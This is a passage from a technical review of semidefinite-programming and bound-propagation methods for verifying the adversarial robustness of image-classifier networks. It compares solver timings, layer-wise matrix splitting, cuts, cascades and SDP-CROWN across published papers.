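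A low-rank solver also needs the program to have a low-rank solution. Boghiu and Simonov decided against such solvers because their programs might not have one. Verification programs seem more likely to have one, since Chiu and Zhang needed a rank of at most 10. But according to *SDP-CROWN*, the running time of Chiu and Zhang's method grows roughly with the cube of the problem size, which is too slow for medium-sized networks. When a program has no strictly feasible matrix, as Ueda and colleagues found for many deep networks, first-order methods may converge very slowly on any processor.

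Only a direct test can show how these effects balance out, and none seems to have been published for cuLoRADS, cuHALLaR or McADMM on verification programs. Boyer and colleagues call GPU solvers promising for certification and cite cuLoRADS, but they ran their own experiments with MOSEK on a CPU. A test would not be hard to set up, since cuHALLaR reads problems in formats compatible with SDPA, a standard for semidefinite programs (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025, *A User Manual for cuHALLaR*). Someone could export the nine programs for one MNIST image, solve them on a GPU, and compare the repaired bounds with MOSEK's.

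### What a timing has to state

The 2018 and 2026 papers leave out much of what a reader needs to compare their times.

| | Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | Maleki and Adibi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 4-core CPU, no model | 6-core CPU, no model |
| Threads and simultaneous solves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Solver | MOSEK through YALMIP, no version | MOSEK through YALMIP, no version |
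| Tolerance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Classes covered by the time | "Per example" | One class, with up to nine per image |
| Stopping rule | Not stated | Stops when one class fails |

A report that gives the tolerance also needs to give the rule for ending a single solve, because a solver that stops at the first valid negative bound does less work than one that continues to the optimum. Precision also matters for GPU solvers. Lian and colleagues warn that times are not comparable when hardware, precision and tolerances differ.

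A paper can state which classes a time covers in a few words, as Boyer and colleagues do when they define theirs as the mean total time per image across all classes. Individual solve times are even more useful, because readers can add them up, spot slow solves such as the 94 minutes for class 4, and work out how much time a different stopping rule would have saved.

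## Making each program smaller or simpler

A verifier solves one program for each of the k−1 wrong classes, so any time saved on each solve, or added by extra constraints, is multiplied by k−1. Saving ten seconds per solve saves a minute and a half on an MNIST image and more than a quarter of an hour on a CIFAR-100 image. Without changing the solver, a verifier can split the lifted matrix into smaller ones, remove neurons whose behaviour is already known, or leave out constraints that hardly affect the bound.

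### Splitting the lifted matrix by layers

Each layer of a deep network depends directly on only the layer before it. The ReLU equation for a neuron in layer 5 contains the neuron's square and its products with layer 4, but nothing from layer 2. The cap on a neuron contains only that neuron, and the objective contains only the last hidden layer. The lifted matrix P still has an entry for every product of a layer-5 neuron and a layer-2 neuron, but only the eigenvalue condition restricts these entries.

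*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) leaves these entries out. It uses one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Each matrix holds the constant, the values in both layers and all their products. Most layers then appear in two matrices, and extra equations set the shared entries equal. The eigenvalue condition applies to each small matrix separately.

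The optimum is the same as with one large matrix. Since P is a table of dot products, the matrix for layers 1 and 2 describes an arrangement of vectors, and so does the matrix for layers 2 and 3. The two agree on every length and angle among the vectors they share, so one arrangement can be rotated to line up its shared vectors with those in the other. The missing products between layers 1 and 3 are then the dot products of the vectors in the combined arrangement. Repeating this along the network fills in all of P without creating a negative eigenvalue. Mathematicians call the technique chordal decomposition, after the kind of graph for which such a completion always exists.

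A common benchmark is an MNIST network called 9×100, which has eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each, followed by the output layer, which is the ninth (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022, *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*).

| | One matrix | Split by layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,585 | One matrix of 885, seven of 201 |
| Distinct entries | 1,256,905 | 534,162 |
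| Equations that make the copies agree | None | 36,057 |

The largest of the smaller matrices still has 885 rows, because the 784 pixels must stay in the same matrix as the first hidden layer. The extra equations also add computing time. The program has about 4,800 linear constraints without them, and adding them gives the Newton system's matrix more than eight times as many rows and columns. Storing that matrix in full would take up to 13 gigabytes.

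Merging some of the small matrices reduces the number of equations. For example, a matrix for hidden layers 1 to 4 would have 401 rows, and one for layers 4 to 8 would have 501. Both are smaller than the matrix that contains the pixels, and this arrangement needs only 10,302 equations. Batten and colleagues use a routine from SparseCoLO, a package for converting sparse programs, to balance matrix size against the number of equations.

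Keeping only the equations for the neuron values and dropping those for the products cut the time per image on the 9×100 network from 470 to 39 seconds, but the share of images certified fell from 35% to 18%, the same as for the linear program. On a wider network, 6×200, the share fell from 92% to 33%, compared with 30% for the linear program. On these networks, nearly all of the semidefinite method's advantage depends on passing the products from one matrix to the next.

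### Seconds per image, not per class

Four papers report times for 9×100 with and without the split. The third is *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023). In all four, the split version also removes neurons that are always off.

| | Full program, per image | Split program, per image | Split program, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
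| Batten and colleagues, 2021 | 2,386 s | 470 s | 52 s |
| Lan and colleagues, 2022 | 11,899 s | 7,119 s | 791 s |
| Lan and colleagues, 2023 | 2,148 s | 446 s | 50 s |
| Boyer and colleagues, 2026 | 6,717 s | 559 s | 62 s |

All four papers report times per image. The last column divides these by nine to give a time per class, which is too low if some runs stopped at the first class that failed. Batten and colleagues write that they solve the problem for every wrong class, and another of their results supports reading their times as totals for an image. On the 500-neuron network trained with a gradient penalty, the full program took 17,726 seconds, or 33 minutes for each of nine classes. Maleki and Adibi measured about 35 minutes per class on a network of that design.

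The 2022 times are much longer, and the split saved only 40%, compared with about 80% in 2021 and 2023. Lan and colleagues explain that they solved the split program directly, without SparseCoLO or the more efficient conversion that Batten and colleagues wrote for MOSEK. Their timings also used bounds from interval arithmetic, which are looser than the bounds in the 2021 tests, so fewer neurons could be identified as always off. Most of the benefit of splitting therefore depends on how well the program is prepared for the solver.

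### Removing neurons that never switch

A stable neuron is either on for every allowed input or off for all of them. Bound propagation finds many of these neurons before the solver starts, and it needs to run only once for all nine programs.

An always-off neuron outputs zero, so every product containing its output is also zero. Deleting the neuron's row and column from P does not change the optimum, as long as the program includes the upper line of the triangle relaxation. Batten and colleagues add this line, which the 2018 version of the semidefinite program omits. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the 2018 version certified fewer images than the linear program at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04.

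Networks with one hidden layer have nothing to split, so the savings come only from removing inactive neurons. The time per image fell from 17,726 to 3,392 seconds on the network trained with a gradient penalty, and from 2,453 to 12 seconds on the one trained against the linear relaxation. The second network's training gave it far more stable neurons.

The smaller matrix alone cannot explain a 200-fold saving, because even deleting all 500 hidden neurons would reduce the operations in an interior-point step only about 18-fold. The rest may come from the solver needing fewer steps. When a neuron is always off, the full program has no strictly feasible matrix, which Ueda and colleagues found troublesome for solvers. Deleting the neuron removes that problem. The full-program times are also averages over just three images.

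An always-on neuron is harder to remove. Its output equals its weighted sum, so the verifier can replace it with a linear expression in the previous layer's values. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 is always on. The ReLU equation for a neuron z in layer 5 contains the product of z and the layer 4 neuron. The replacement turns this into products of z with layer 3 values, and the split matrices have no entries for those products.

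Boyer and colleagues put bounds on the missing products instead. If x lies between 0 and 1 and z between 0 and 2, then

max(0, 2x + z − 2) ≤ xz ≤ min(2x, z)

At x = 0.5 and z = 1, the true product is 0.5, but these bounds allow anything from 0 to 1. In general, the error can reach a quarter of the range of x times the range of z. Such bounds replace each affected ReLU equation with four inequalities. The inequalities hold for every real input, so the certificate is still valid, but the relaxation is looser.

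Suppose that each layer of 100 neurons has 40 that are always off, 40 that are always on and 20 that can switch. Removing the off neurons shrinks a matrix for two hidden layers from 201 rows to 121, and also removing the on neurons shrinks it to 41. The matrix that includes the pixels shrinks only from 885 rows to 845 and then to 805. The number of equations linking two matrices falls from 5,151 to 1,891 and then to 231, so in this example removing the on neurons probably saves more time by reducing the number of equations than by shrinking the largest matrix. Boyer and colleagues keep the on neurons in the last hidden layer because the objective contains them.

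They tested the second removal on a 9×100 network, comparing it with removing only the off neurons. For the program with one wrong class and extra cuts, it reduced the time by more than 50% regardless of how many neurons were stable. Without the cuts, it reduced the time by more than 40% on images with more than twice as many on neurons as switching ones. On such images, a 40% saving would reduce the 559 seconds in the table to about 335, or 37 seconds per class.

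The bounds got worse, but less so on images with more stable neurons, even though removing more neurons replaces more exact products with approximations. This is probably because narrow neuron ranges make more neurons stable and also tighten the product bounds. Boyer and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds for neurons that are on would reduce the loss. The share of images certified fell most in their joint program for all classes.

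### Leaving out constraints

Removing a constraint cannot lower the bound, so any certificate from the smaller program is still valid. A constraint is not worth keeping if removing it barely changes the bound and lets the solver finish sooner.

Maleki and Adibi ran both the full program and a reduced one on the handwritten 3. The reduced program cut the time per class from 31–38 minutes to 13–19, and the total from 315 minutes to 135. None of the nine bounds rose by more than 0.0002. Class 3, the narrowest pass on the 8 at radius 0.2, still passed, with its bound moving from −0.00028 to −0.00023.

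It is unclear exactly which constraints the reduced program leaves out, and anyone who wants to reproduce the savings would first have to work that out. Maleki and Adibi say that their experiments remove the equation z(z − s) = 0 and the inequality z ≥ s, where s is a neuron's weighted sum. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because nothing would then limit how large a neuron's output could be, and the bounds would be infinite. Their appendix describes a reduced program that keeps the equation and drops both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s. That must be a different program, because it gave +0.0355 for class 2 of the 8 at radius 0.1, whereas the reduced program in the timing tests gave −0.179.

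Maleki and Adibi use the reduced program in a scheme called stepwise relaxation. It tries a very loose program first, then the reduced one if the image is not certified, and finally the full one. A faster version skips steps expected to bring little improvement. The table gives average minutes per image on the network trained with a gradient penalty.

| Radius | Certified | Full program | Stepwise | Fast stepwise | Reduced program alone |
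|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 329 | 231 | 192 | 152 |
| 0.15 | 84% | 318 | 221 | 170 | 144 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 296 | 240 | 140 | 121 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 156 | 206 | 84 | 66 |

The reduced program alone is fastest at every radius, and it certifies the same share of images as the full program. The other stages in both stepwise schemes bring no benefit on this network. Every image has to go through the loosest program, which certifies 42% of images at radius 0.1 and none at the larger radii.

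At radius 0.25, the stepwise scheme takes 206 minutes, 31.98% longer than the full program's 156, though the paper lists this difference as a speedup. The reduced program fails to certify 78% of the images, and the scheme then runs the full program on these, which certifies none of them.

The stepwise times look like calculations rather than separate measurements. All eight match a formula in the paper that adds the average time for each stage, weighted by the share of images that reach it. At radius 0.1, for example,

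103.56 + 0.58 × 152.41 + 0.12 × 328.98 ≈ 231.4 minutes

The formula uses the average time for all images as the time for a failed image, although runs on failed images usually stop early. At 37 minutes per solve, images that fail at radius 0.25 take about 106 minutes on the full program. With that figure, the stepwise time falls to about 167 minutes, which is still longer than solving the full program straight away.

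The same formula shows when an easier program is worth trying first. If the easier program takes time t₁ and certifies a share p of the images, and the next program takes time t₂, trying the easier one first saves p·t₂. This reduces the total time when t₁ < p·t₂. The loosest program doesn't meet this condition even at radius 0.1, where it takes 104 minutes and saves 0.42 × 152 = 64 minutes.

A verifier could save more time by moving individual classes, rather than whole images, to the tighter program, because a negative bound from a loose program already rules out that class. On the 8 at radius 0.1, the program in the appendix failed only on class 2. One full solve of 42 minutes would have completed the certificate, instead of the nine that took 338 minutes.

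### Why extra cuts can cost more than they gain

Tighter programs certify more images, and the usual way to tighten one is to add cuts. Unlike the methods above, cuts lengthen the solve for every wrong class, including those the program could already rule out.

Lan and colleagues build cuts by multiplying two inequalities that are already in the program. If x is at most 1 and z at most 2, then (1 − x)(2 − z) cannot be negative, which gives the cut

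P[xz] ≥ 2P[x] + P[z] − 2

This is one of the inequalities that Boyer and colleagues use when a product has no entry in any matrix. Here the product does have an entry, and the cut limits it further.

There are so many possible products that adding every useful cut of this kind to 9×100 would mean about 1.2 million inequalities, in a program that otherwise has around 41,000 constraints. Lan and colleagues therefore leave out the cuts on products within a layer. For products between neighbouring layers, they rank the cuts by the size of the network's weights, because a large weight means the two values affect each other strongly. They add the top 10% first, and solve again with 20% if that is not enough. At 20%, each pair of hidden layers gets 6,000 cuts. In their tests on small random networks, the first 20% brought most of the improvement, while the running time grew faster as they added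 more.

On the 9×100 network, with bounds from interval arithmetic, the cuts raised the share of images certified from 22% to 56% and the time per image from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds. But the total time divided by the number of certificates fell from about 9 hours to 5.4. The times are averages over only five images.

Boyer and colleagues got a very different result with 10% of the cuts. On their version of 9×100, the time per image rose about 7-fold, from 559 to 3,699 seconds, and the number of certified images stayed at 41 out of 96. On 9×200, the time rose about 13-fold, from 906 to 12,184 seconds, and the number stayed at 56 out of 100.

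The quality of the bounds on individual neurons may explain much of the disagreement. Boyer and colleagues took theirs from α,β-CROWN, which gives much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, so the cuts may have had less looseness to remove. Results on a larger network, with 1,024 neurons per layer, support this explanation. In 2022, with interval arithmetic, the split program certified no images without cuts and 82% with them, at 5,883 seconds per image. In 2023, Lan and colleagues used tighter neuron bounds and certified 83% without cuts, in 1,883 seconds. Tightening the bounds takes less computation than adding cuts, because the verifier computes the bounds once per image, whereas the cuts add work to every solve. With tighter bounds on 9×100, however, Lan and colleagues' cuts still raised the certified share from 35% to 70%.

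*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that solves the semidefinite program, adds linear constraints that rule out its false optimum, and solves again. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. But each round requires solving the full, unsplit program again as well as a linear program, and Lan and colleagues consider this unlikely to scale. With nine classes, three rounds per class would mean 27 semidefinite solves for one image.

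The 2023 method solves the ordinary split program first, and only if the bound fails does it solve a series of tighter programs of about the same size. On 9×100, this raised the certified share from 35% to 47% and the average time from 446 to 625 seconds. The verifier could likewise add cuts only for classes that the plain program fails to rule out. An image with one difficult class would then need one long solve instead of nine.

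## Ruling out classes with cheaper tests first

A wrong class needs no semidefinite program if a faster method has already proved that its margin is negative. Bound propagation computes upper bounds on the margins of all the wrong classes at once, so a verifier can run it first and use the semidefinite solver only on the classes it doesn't rule out.

### All the margins in one pass

Bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines. Take a neuron whose weighted sum s can lie anywhere between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output z satisfies

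αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top of the triangle in the linear program. The margin is a weighted sum of neuron values, cᵀz, so an upper bound on it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive weight and the lower line for the others. This gives a linear function of the weighted sums, which are themselves linear in the previous layer's values. Repeating the step back to the input gives a linear function of the pixels, a₀ + aᵀx′, that is never below the margin. Its maximum over the allowed images x′ is

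a₀ + aᵀx + ε Σ|a_k|

where x is the original image. CROWN picks each α by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves the α values by gradient steps.

Only the starting vector c depends on the wrong class, so the verifier can stack the k−1 vectors as the rows of a matrix and carry them back through the network together, using matrix products that suit a GPU. On the 784-500-10 network, each row takes about 392,000 multiplications once the bounds on the hidden neurons are available. All nine rows take about 3.5 million, while one interior-point step on one class takes an estimated 13.5 trillion operations.

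In a deeper network, most of the work is computing the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, which the method does by treating each neuron as if it were an output. For the 9×100 MNIST network, this takes about 150 million multiplications. Computing 9 margins adds about 1% to that, 99 would add about 10%, and 999 would roughly double it. By contrast, with one semidefinite program per class, going from 9 to 999 wrong classes multiplies the work by 111.

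Faster tests give looser bounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, describe bound propagation as a quick way to bound the optimum of the linear program, so its bound cannot be tighter than the linear program's when both use the same neuron bounds. In the earlier two-neuron example, adding the two upper lines gives a bound of 3ε, the same as the linear program, while the semidefinite program gives 2.41ε.

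### A cascade that filters whole images

Maleki and Adibi's paper is mainly about a cascade, which runs several verifiers on an image in order of increasing cost and stops at the first one that certifies it. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the verifiers' average times per image, and let r_i be the share of images still uncertified after the first i verifiers. For N images, the formula in Maleki and Adibi becomes

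total time = N (T₁ + r₁T₂ + r₂T₃ + …)

Every certificate is a proof, so the cascade certifies at least as many images as the best verifier in it. In the main experiment, the cascade has two stages, a linear test and then the full semidefinite program. The linear test follows the same rule as CROWN, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The table shows the results at a radius of 0.1.

| | Network trained with a gradient penalty | Network trained against the linear relaxation |
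|---|---|---|
| Linear test certifies | 42% | 82% |
| Semidefinite program certifies | 88% | 88% |
| Cascade certifies | 88% | 88% |
| Semidefinite program alone, per image | 329 minutes | 329 minutes |
| Cascade, per image | 191 minutes | 59 minutes |

The cascade times appear to be calculated rather than measured. The linear test leaves 58% of the images on the first network and 18% on the second, and multiplying 328.98 by these percentages gives the cascade times of 190.8 and 59.2. The same multiplication reproduces the cascade times at the other three radii. It assumes that the linear test takes no time and that the remaining images take as long, on average, as the whole set.

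Leaving the linear test's running time out of the total makes little difference, because the test takes only a few million multiplications. Even if it took the five minutes that Raghunathan and colleagues reported for their linear program, the first network's total would be only 196 minutes.

The assumption about the remaining images also matters little at this radius. It slightly understates the saving, because the linear test removes images that the semidefinite program would have certified, each of which would have needed all nine solves. At 37 minutes per solve, removing 42% of the images saves an average of 140 minutes per image and leaves 189, close to the published 191. The same correction lowers the second network's figure from 59 to 56.

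The 59-minute figure for the second network has a more serious problem, because it is based on semidefinite running times identical to the first network's. The certified shares also match at every radius, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. In Batten and colleagues' tests, the full program took about seven times as long on a network trained with a gradient penalty as on one trained against the linear relaxation, so the cascade could take far less than 59 minutes on the second network. The linear test's 82% does not depend on the semidefinite results, so the cascade would still avoid most of the semidefinite work.

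At larger radii, the linear test certifies only 14% of the images on the first network, so the cascade saves little computation. But the cascade certifies more images than the semidefinite program alone, with 68% compared with 66% at a radius of 0.2, and 36% compared with 22% at 0.25. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some images. The 2018 program also omits the upper line of the triangle, so it can be looser than the linear test. Still, 36% is the sum of 14% and 22%, so no image at radius 0.25 passed both tests. This is surprising, because the semidefinite program should usually certify an image that the linear test can certify. Solver failures or a mistake in the count may be responsible.

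### Filtering by class

If even one wrong class remains, the cascade sends the image to the next stage, which starts again on all nine. Stepwise relaxation wastes time in the same way. On the handwritten 8 that failed only on class 2, one 42-minute solve could have replaced nine that took 338 minutes in total.

A negative bound from a cheaper test rules out a class, so a verifier that filters by class runs the semidefinite program only on the classes without one. If a share r of the images remains, with an average of q classes each, the semidefinite stage takes at most r × q × t per image, averaged over all images, where t is the time per solve. The table applies this formula to the first network, with 58% of the images remaining and 37 minutes per solve.

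| Classes left per remaining image | Semidefinite solves per image | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 86 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 193 |

The last row shows the computation needed to filter by image if no check stops early. Maleki and Adibi don't report how many classes remain after their linear test, so the reduction in computation for their images is unknown. The count would be easy to obtain, because the linear test already produces a bound for every class.

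Filtering by class can also certify more images. Suppose the linear test fails only on class 2 and the semidefinite program fails only on class 5. Neither method certifies the image on its own, so the cascade reports a failure. But together the two methods rule out every wrong class, which is all a certificate requires.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can rule out classes with a faster test first. MathWorks's documentation for the verifier's MATLAB interface describes an option, off by default, that runs the slower α-CROWN pass only on classes that CROWN hasn't ruled out. Boyer and colleagues also remove some classes before solving their joint program.

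Separating the classes matters more when α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. This method picks a neuron that could be on or off and splits the problem into one case for each. That neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until every case has a negative bound, it finds an attack, or time runs out.

GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2022, searches one class at a time if the classes need separate searches. It starts with the easiest, whose α-CROWN bound is closest to zero. The best order for semidefinite programs is the reverse, because trying the most dangerous class first can end the check early. GCP-CROWN leaves the hardest classes until last because a general-purpose optimiser looks for cuts for each class alongside the search. More cuts are then available when the hardest classes are searched, which is where the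 extra time helps most. However, if one class is impossible to rule out, the search may use up time on the easy ones first.

### Semidefinite tightness inside the fast test

A tighter fast test would leave fewer classes for the slow one. *SDP-CROWN* tightens the fast test for ℓ2 perturbations. Under these perturbations, the allowed images form a ball, but ordinary bound propagation uses linear bounds that hold on a whole box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the corners are about 55 times as far.

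*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes of the lines from bound propagation and recomputes only their constant term, so that the bound needs to hold only on the ball. Suppose the weighted sums s of one layer lie within distance ρ of a centre ŝ, and the quantity to bound is wᵀReLU(s). With slopes g and any λ > 0, and with the signs adapted to an upper bound,

wᵀReLU(s) ≤ gᵀs + ½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖ŝ‖²) + Σφ_i²/λ ]

φ_i = max(w_i − g_i + λŝ_i, g_i − λŝ_i, 0)

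The number λ is a penalty for leaving the ball. Adding this penalty to the objective separates the neurons, so a short calculation gives the worst case for each. The paper derives the formula from the dual of a semidefinite program with one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron. A full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons, whereas this bound adds one unknown per layer. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust λ by gradient steps along with the α values.

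If the centre is zero, the best λ gives a constant of ρ√(Σφ_i²). The box gives ρΣφ_i, which can be up to √n times as large.

In the paper's worked example, the margin is |x₁ − x₂| and the input lies within distance 1 of (1, 1). Ordinary bound propagation gives an upper bound of 2, which is the exact maximum on the surrounding square but too high for the disc. The new bound is √2, the exact maximum on the disc.

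The largest test used 200 images and a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, at a perturbation radius of 8/255. PGD gave an upper bound of 72.5% on the verified accuracy.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| GCP-CROWN | 6.0% | 286 s |
| BICCOS, which also adds cuts | 6.0% | 282 s |
| β-CROWN, branch and bound without cuts | 5.0% | 289 s |
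| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |

The networks in this comparison favour the new method, SDP-CROWN. A plain Lipschitz bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, certified 47.5% of the images almost instantly. It certified that many because the researchers had retrained all the networks to keep the product small. The retraining also helps SDP-CROWN, which uses the same factors to propagate the ball from one layer to the next. The retrained networks are not very accurate. The small fully connected one gets only 79% of MNIST images right.

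*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SDP-CROWN on networks trained without this restriction. One was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose product of stretch factors is 632, compared with about 5 for the 65,000-neuron network. SDP-CROWN certified 9% of the images at a radius of 32/255, while PGD attacks showed that at most 63.5% could be certified.

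Their new version certified 39.5% of the same images in 25 seconds each, and 49% with branch and bound. A layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted, stretched ellipsoid. The 2025 method encloses this in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes, while the new one keeps the tilt. Doing this exactly would require a large semidefinite condition, so the researchers use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It relies on the fact that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The new version also adjusts the slopes, which the old one took from α-CROWN.

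On the 65,000-neuron network, the new version certified 66.5% of images at 7.7 seconds per image. Adding branch and bound raised these figures to 70.5% and 14.3 seconds. The 2025 method took 38.5 seconds on the same newer hardware, so faster processors explain only part of the improvement from 73 seconds.

A full semidefinite program can still be tighter than SDP-CROWN, the 2025 method. On the small MNIST network at a radius of 1.0, Chiu and Zhang's low-rank solver certified 53% of the images in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds. The 2026 version with branch and bound reached 49.5% in 8 seconds. The 2026 paper gives a PGD limit of 50.5% here, which is below the 53% reported for the full program. If both papers used the same images and weights, one of these figures is wrong.

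### What remains open for per-pixel changes

These results do not carry over to per-pixel changes. The allowed images then form a box, so the method has no smaller ball to exploit at the input. Salman and colleagues showed that, on a box, bound propagation's lines are essentially the best possible for methods that treat each neuron separately. An ℓ2 radius of 8/255 also allows a much weaker attack than a per-pixel radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to that amount at once.

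There is still something to gain after the first layer, where several weighted sums depend on the same pixels. The two-neuron example shows how much. Since ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2, the total output is

z₁ + z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 + (|s₁| + |s₂|)/2

The first part equals x₁, which is at most ε. For the second part, s₁² + s₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4ε², so |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 2√2 ε. The total is therefore at most (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, the same bound the full semidefinite program gives.

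Chiu and colleagues extend their method to per-pixel changes in an appendix. With the best choice of parameters, the formula for this case gives exactly this value in the example. But their experiments cover only ℓ2 perturbations, so it is unknown whether the formula would rule out more classes than α-CROWN on a real network, or how long it would take.

### Full semidefinite programs and current verifiers

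Bound propagation uses a looser relaxation than the semidefinite program, but it is so fast that branch and bound can more than make up for the difference. On one CIFAR-10 network from the oval20 benchmark, β-CROWN averaged 208,000 subproblems and 118 seconds per property, mostly because of the 3% of properties that timed out after an hour. GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes, averaged about 2,600 subproblems and 4 seconds, and solved every property.

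Zhang and colleagues also compared these verifiers with SDP-FO, the first-order semidefinite solver, on seven of the networks that Dathathri and colleagues used. The table shows verified accuracy under per-pixel changes for three of these networks.

| Network and radius | PGD limit | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76.5% | 43.4% in over 20 hours | 70.5% in 21 s | 72.0% in 20 s |
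| CIFAR-10, 10,000 activations, 2/255 | 50.0% | 39.6% in over 25 hours | 44.0% in 6 s | 48.5% in 10 s |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations, 2/255 | 65.0% | 32.8% in over 25 hours | 46.5% in 32 s | 48.5% in 58 s |

On the other four networks, GCP-CROWN certified 8 to 13 percentage points more than SDP-FO. The times are per image, and 25 hours is close to the 27 hours estimated earlier for nine runs of up to three hours each. The image samples probably differ, since Dathathri and colleagues reported PGD limits of 53.8% and 64.0% for the two CIFAR-10 networks, so gaps of a few points mean little. SDP-FO's results also aren't the best a semidefinite program could achieve, since tighter neuron bounds improve them, but SDP-FO would need a very large improvement to compete with a method that takes seconds.

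Competition results also favour bound propagation. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that the α,β-CROWN team won VNN-COMP for the fourth year in a row. The tool won again in 2026. *SDP-CROWN* notes that many other highly ranked entrants use bound propagation too. The competition is broad, and its 2025 edition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, with all tools run on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The α,β-CROWN team has continued to improve the method with *Clip and Verify* (2025), which adds two GPU procedures that shrink the set of inputs under consideration and tighten the bounds on neurons in any layer.

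Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite programs too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. On smaller networks, these programs can still be useful as a last test for the few classes that branch and bound leaves undecided. On the 10,000-activation network in the table, GCP-CROWN left 1.5% of the images neither certified nor successfully attacked. If one class remained on each of those images, SDP-FO would need up to about three hours per image instead of more than a day. It is not known how many of those images it would certify.

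## Covering all classes with a single semidefinite program

The methods so far shorten the loop over wrong classes or speed up each pass, whereas joint certification removes the loop. Boyer and colleagues make the choice of wrong class an extra unknown, so one semidefinite program bounds the margins of all the classes. On a 100-class dataset, their program took an average of 35 minutes per image, while looping over the classes took at least 20 hours for the one image they tried. On one ten-class network, however, the joint program was slower than the loop and certified fewer images.

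### One maximum over inputs and classes

An image is robust if the highest of its k−1 worst-case margins is negative. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* writes this as a single optimisation over both the input and the wrong class. It is difficult to express the highest of several scores in a form that a solver can handle.

Boyer and colleagues introduce a selector β_j for each wrong class j, which equals 1 if the attacker aims for that class and 0 otherwise. The exact joint problem is

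maximise Σ_j β_j f_j(x′) − f_y(x′), with Σ_j β_j = 1 and each β_j equal to 0 or 1

over all allowed images x′. Their main theorem shows that its optimum equals the highest of the margins m_j. (They subtract the scores in the opposite order, so their version refers to the smallest.) The reason is simple. For any image, the best choice of β selects the wrong class with the highest score. The best image for that choice then reaches the worst-case margin of the selected class. Compared with the problem for a single class, the joint problem has only k−1 extra variables and one extra constraint.

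Exact verifiers had already combined the classes in this way. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) add layers to the end of the network that take the maximum over the classes and output a single number whose sign shows whether the network is robust. One search then replaces a separate query for each class, although they note that this reformulation doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

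Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, model the maximum with whole-number variables. If t is the highest of several scores, each score f_i gets an indicator a_i, exactly one indicator equals 1, and

f_i ≤ t ≤ f_i + (1 − a_i)(u − l_i)

Here l_i is the lowest possible value of f_i, and u is the highest possible value of any other score. If a_i is 1, t must equal f_i. If a_i is 0, the upper limit on t is too high to have any effect.

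This works only because the indicators are whole numbers. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a single linear program cannot express the maximum, because "class 1 wins or class 2 wins" joins two conditions with an "or". *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* says that linear methods can include the maximum in their model, but a linear program can include it only as a relaxation.

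Such a relaxation can be loose. Suppose two wrong classes have margins between −2 and −0.2, so neither can win. With both indicators at ½, the formula above still allows t = −0.2 + ½ × 1.8 = 0.7. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give tighter formulations of the maximum. An integer solver can also remove the looseness by trying each indicator at 0 and at 1. A semidefinite program solved once does not branch, so any looseness from fractional indicators stays in the bound.

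Integer models can be fast when few neurons can switch. Tjeng and colleagues ran theirs on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 hidden neurons, of which about 55 could switch on a typical image at a radius of 0.1. Verification took 3.7 seconds per image on average and found either a proof or an attack for every test image. On a network with 500 hidden neurons, of which about 298 could switch, the average rose to 312 seconds and many images reached the 20-minute limit.

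### Adding selectors to the lifted matrix

The objective of the joint problem multiplies each selector by a score, which is a weighted sum of the neuron values in the last hidden layer. The relaxation therefore needs an entry for every product of a selector and one of these values. Boyer and colleagues split the lifted matrix by layers and add the selectors β only to the last of the smaller matrices, which also holds the constant and the last two hidden layers.

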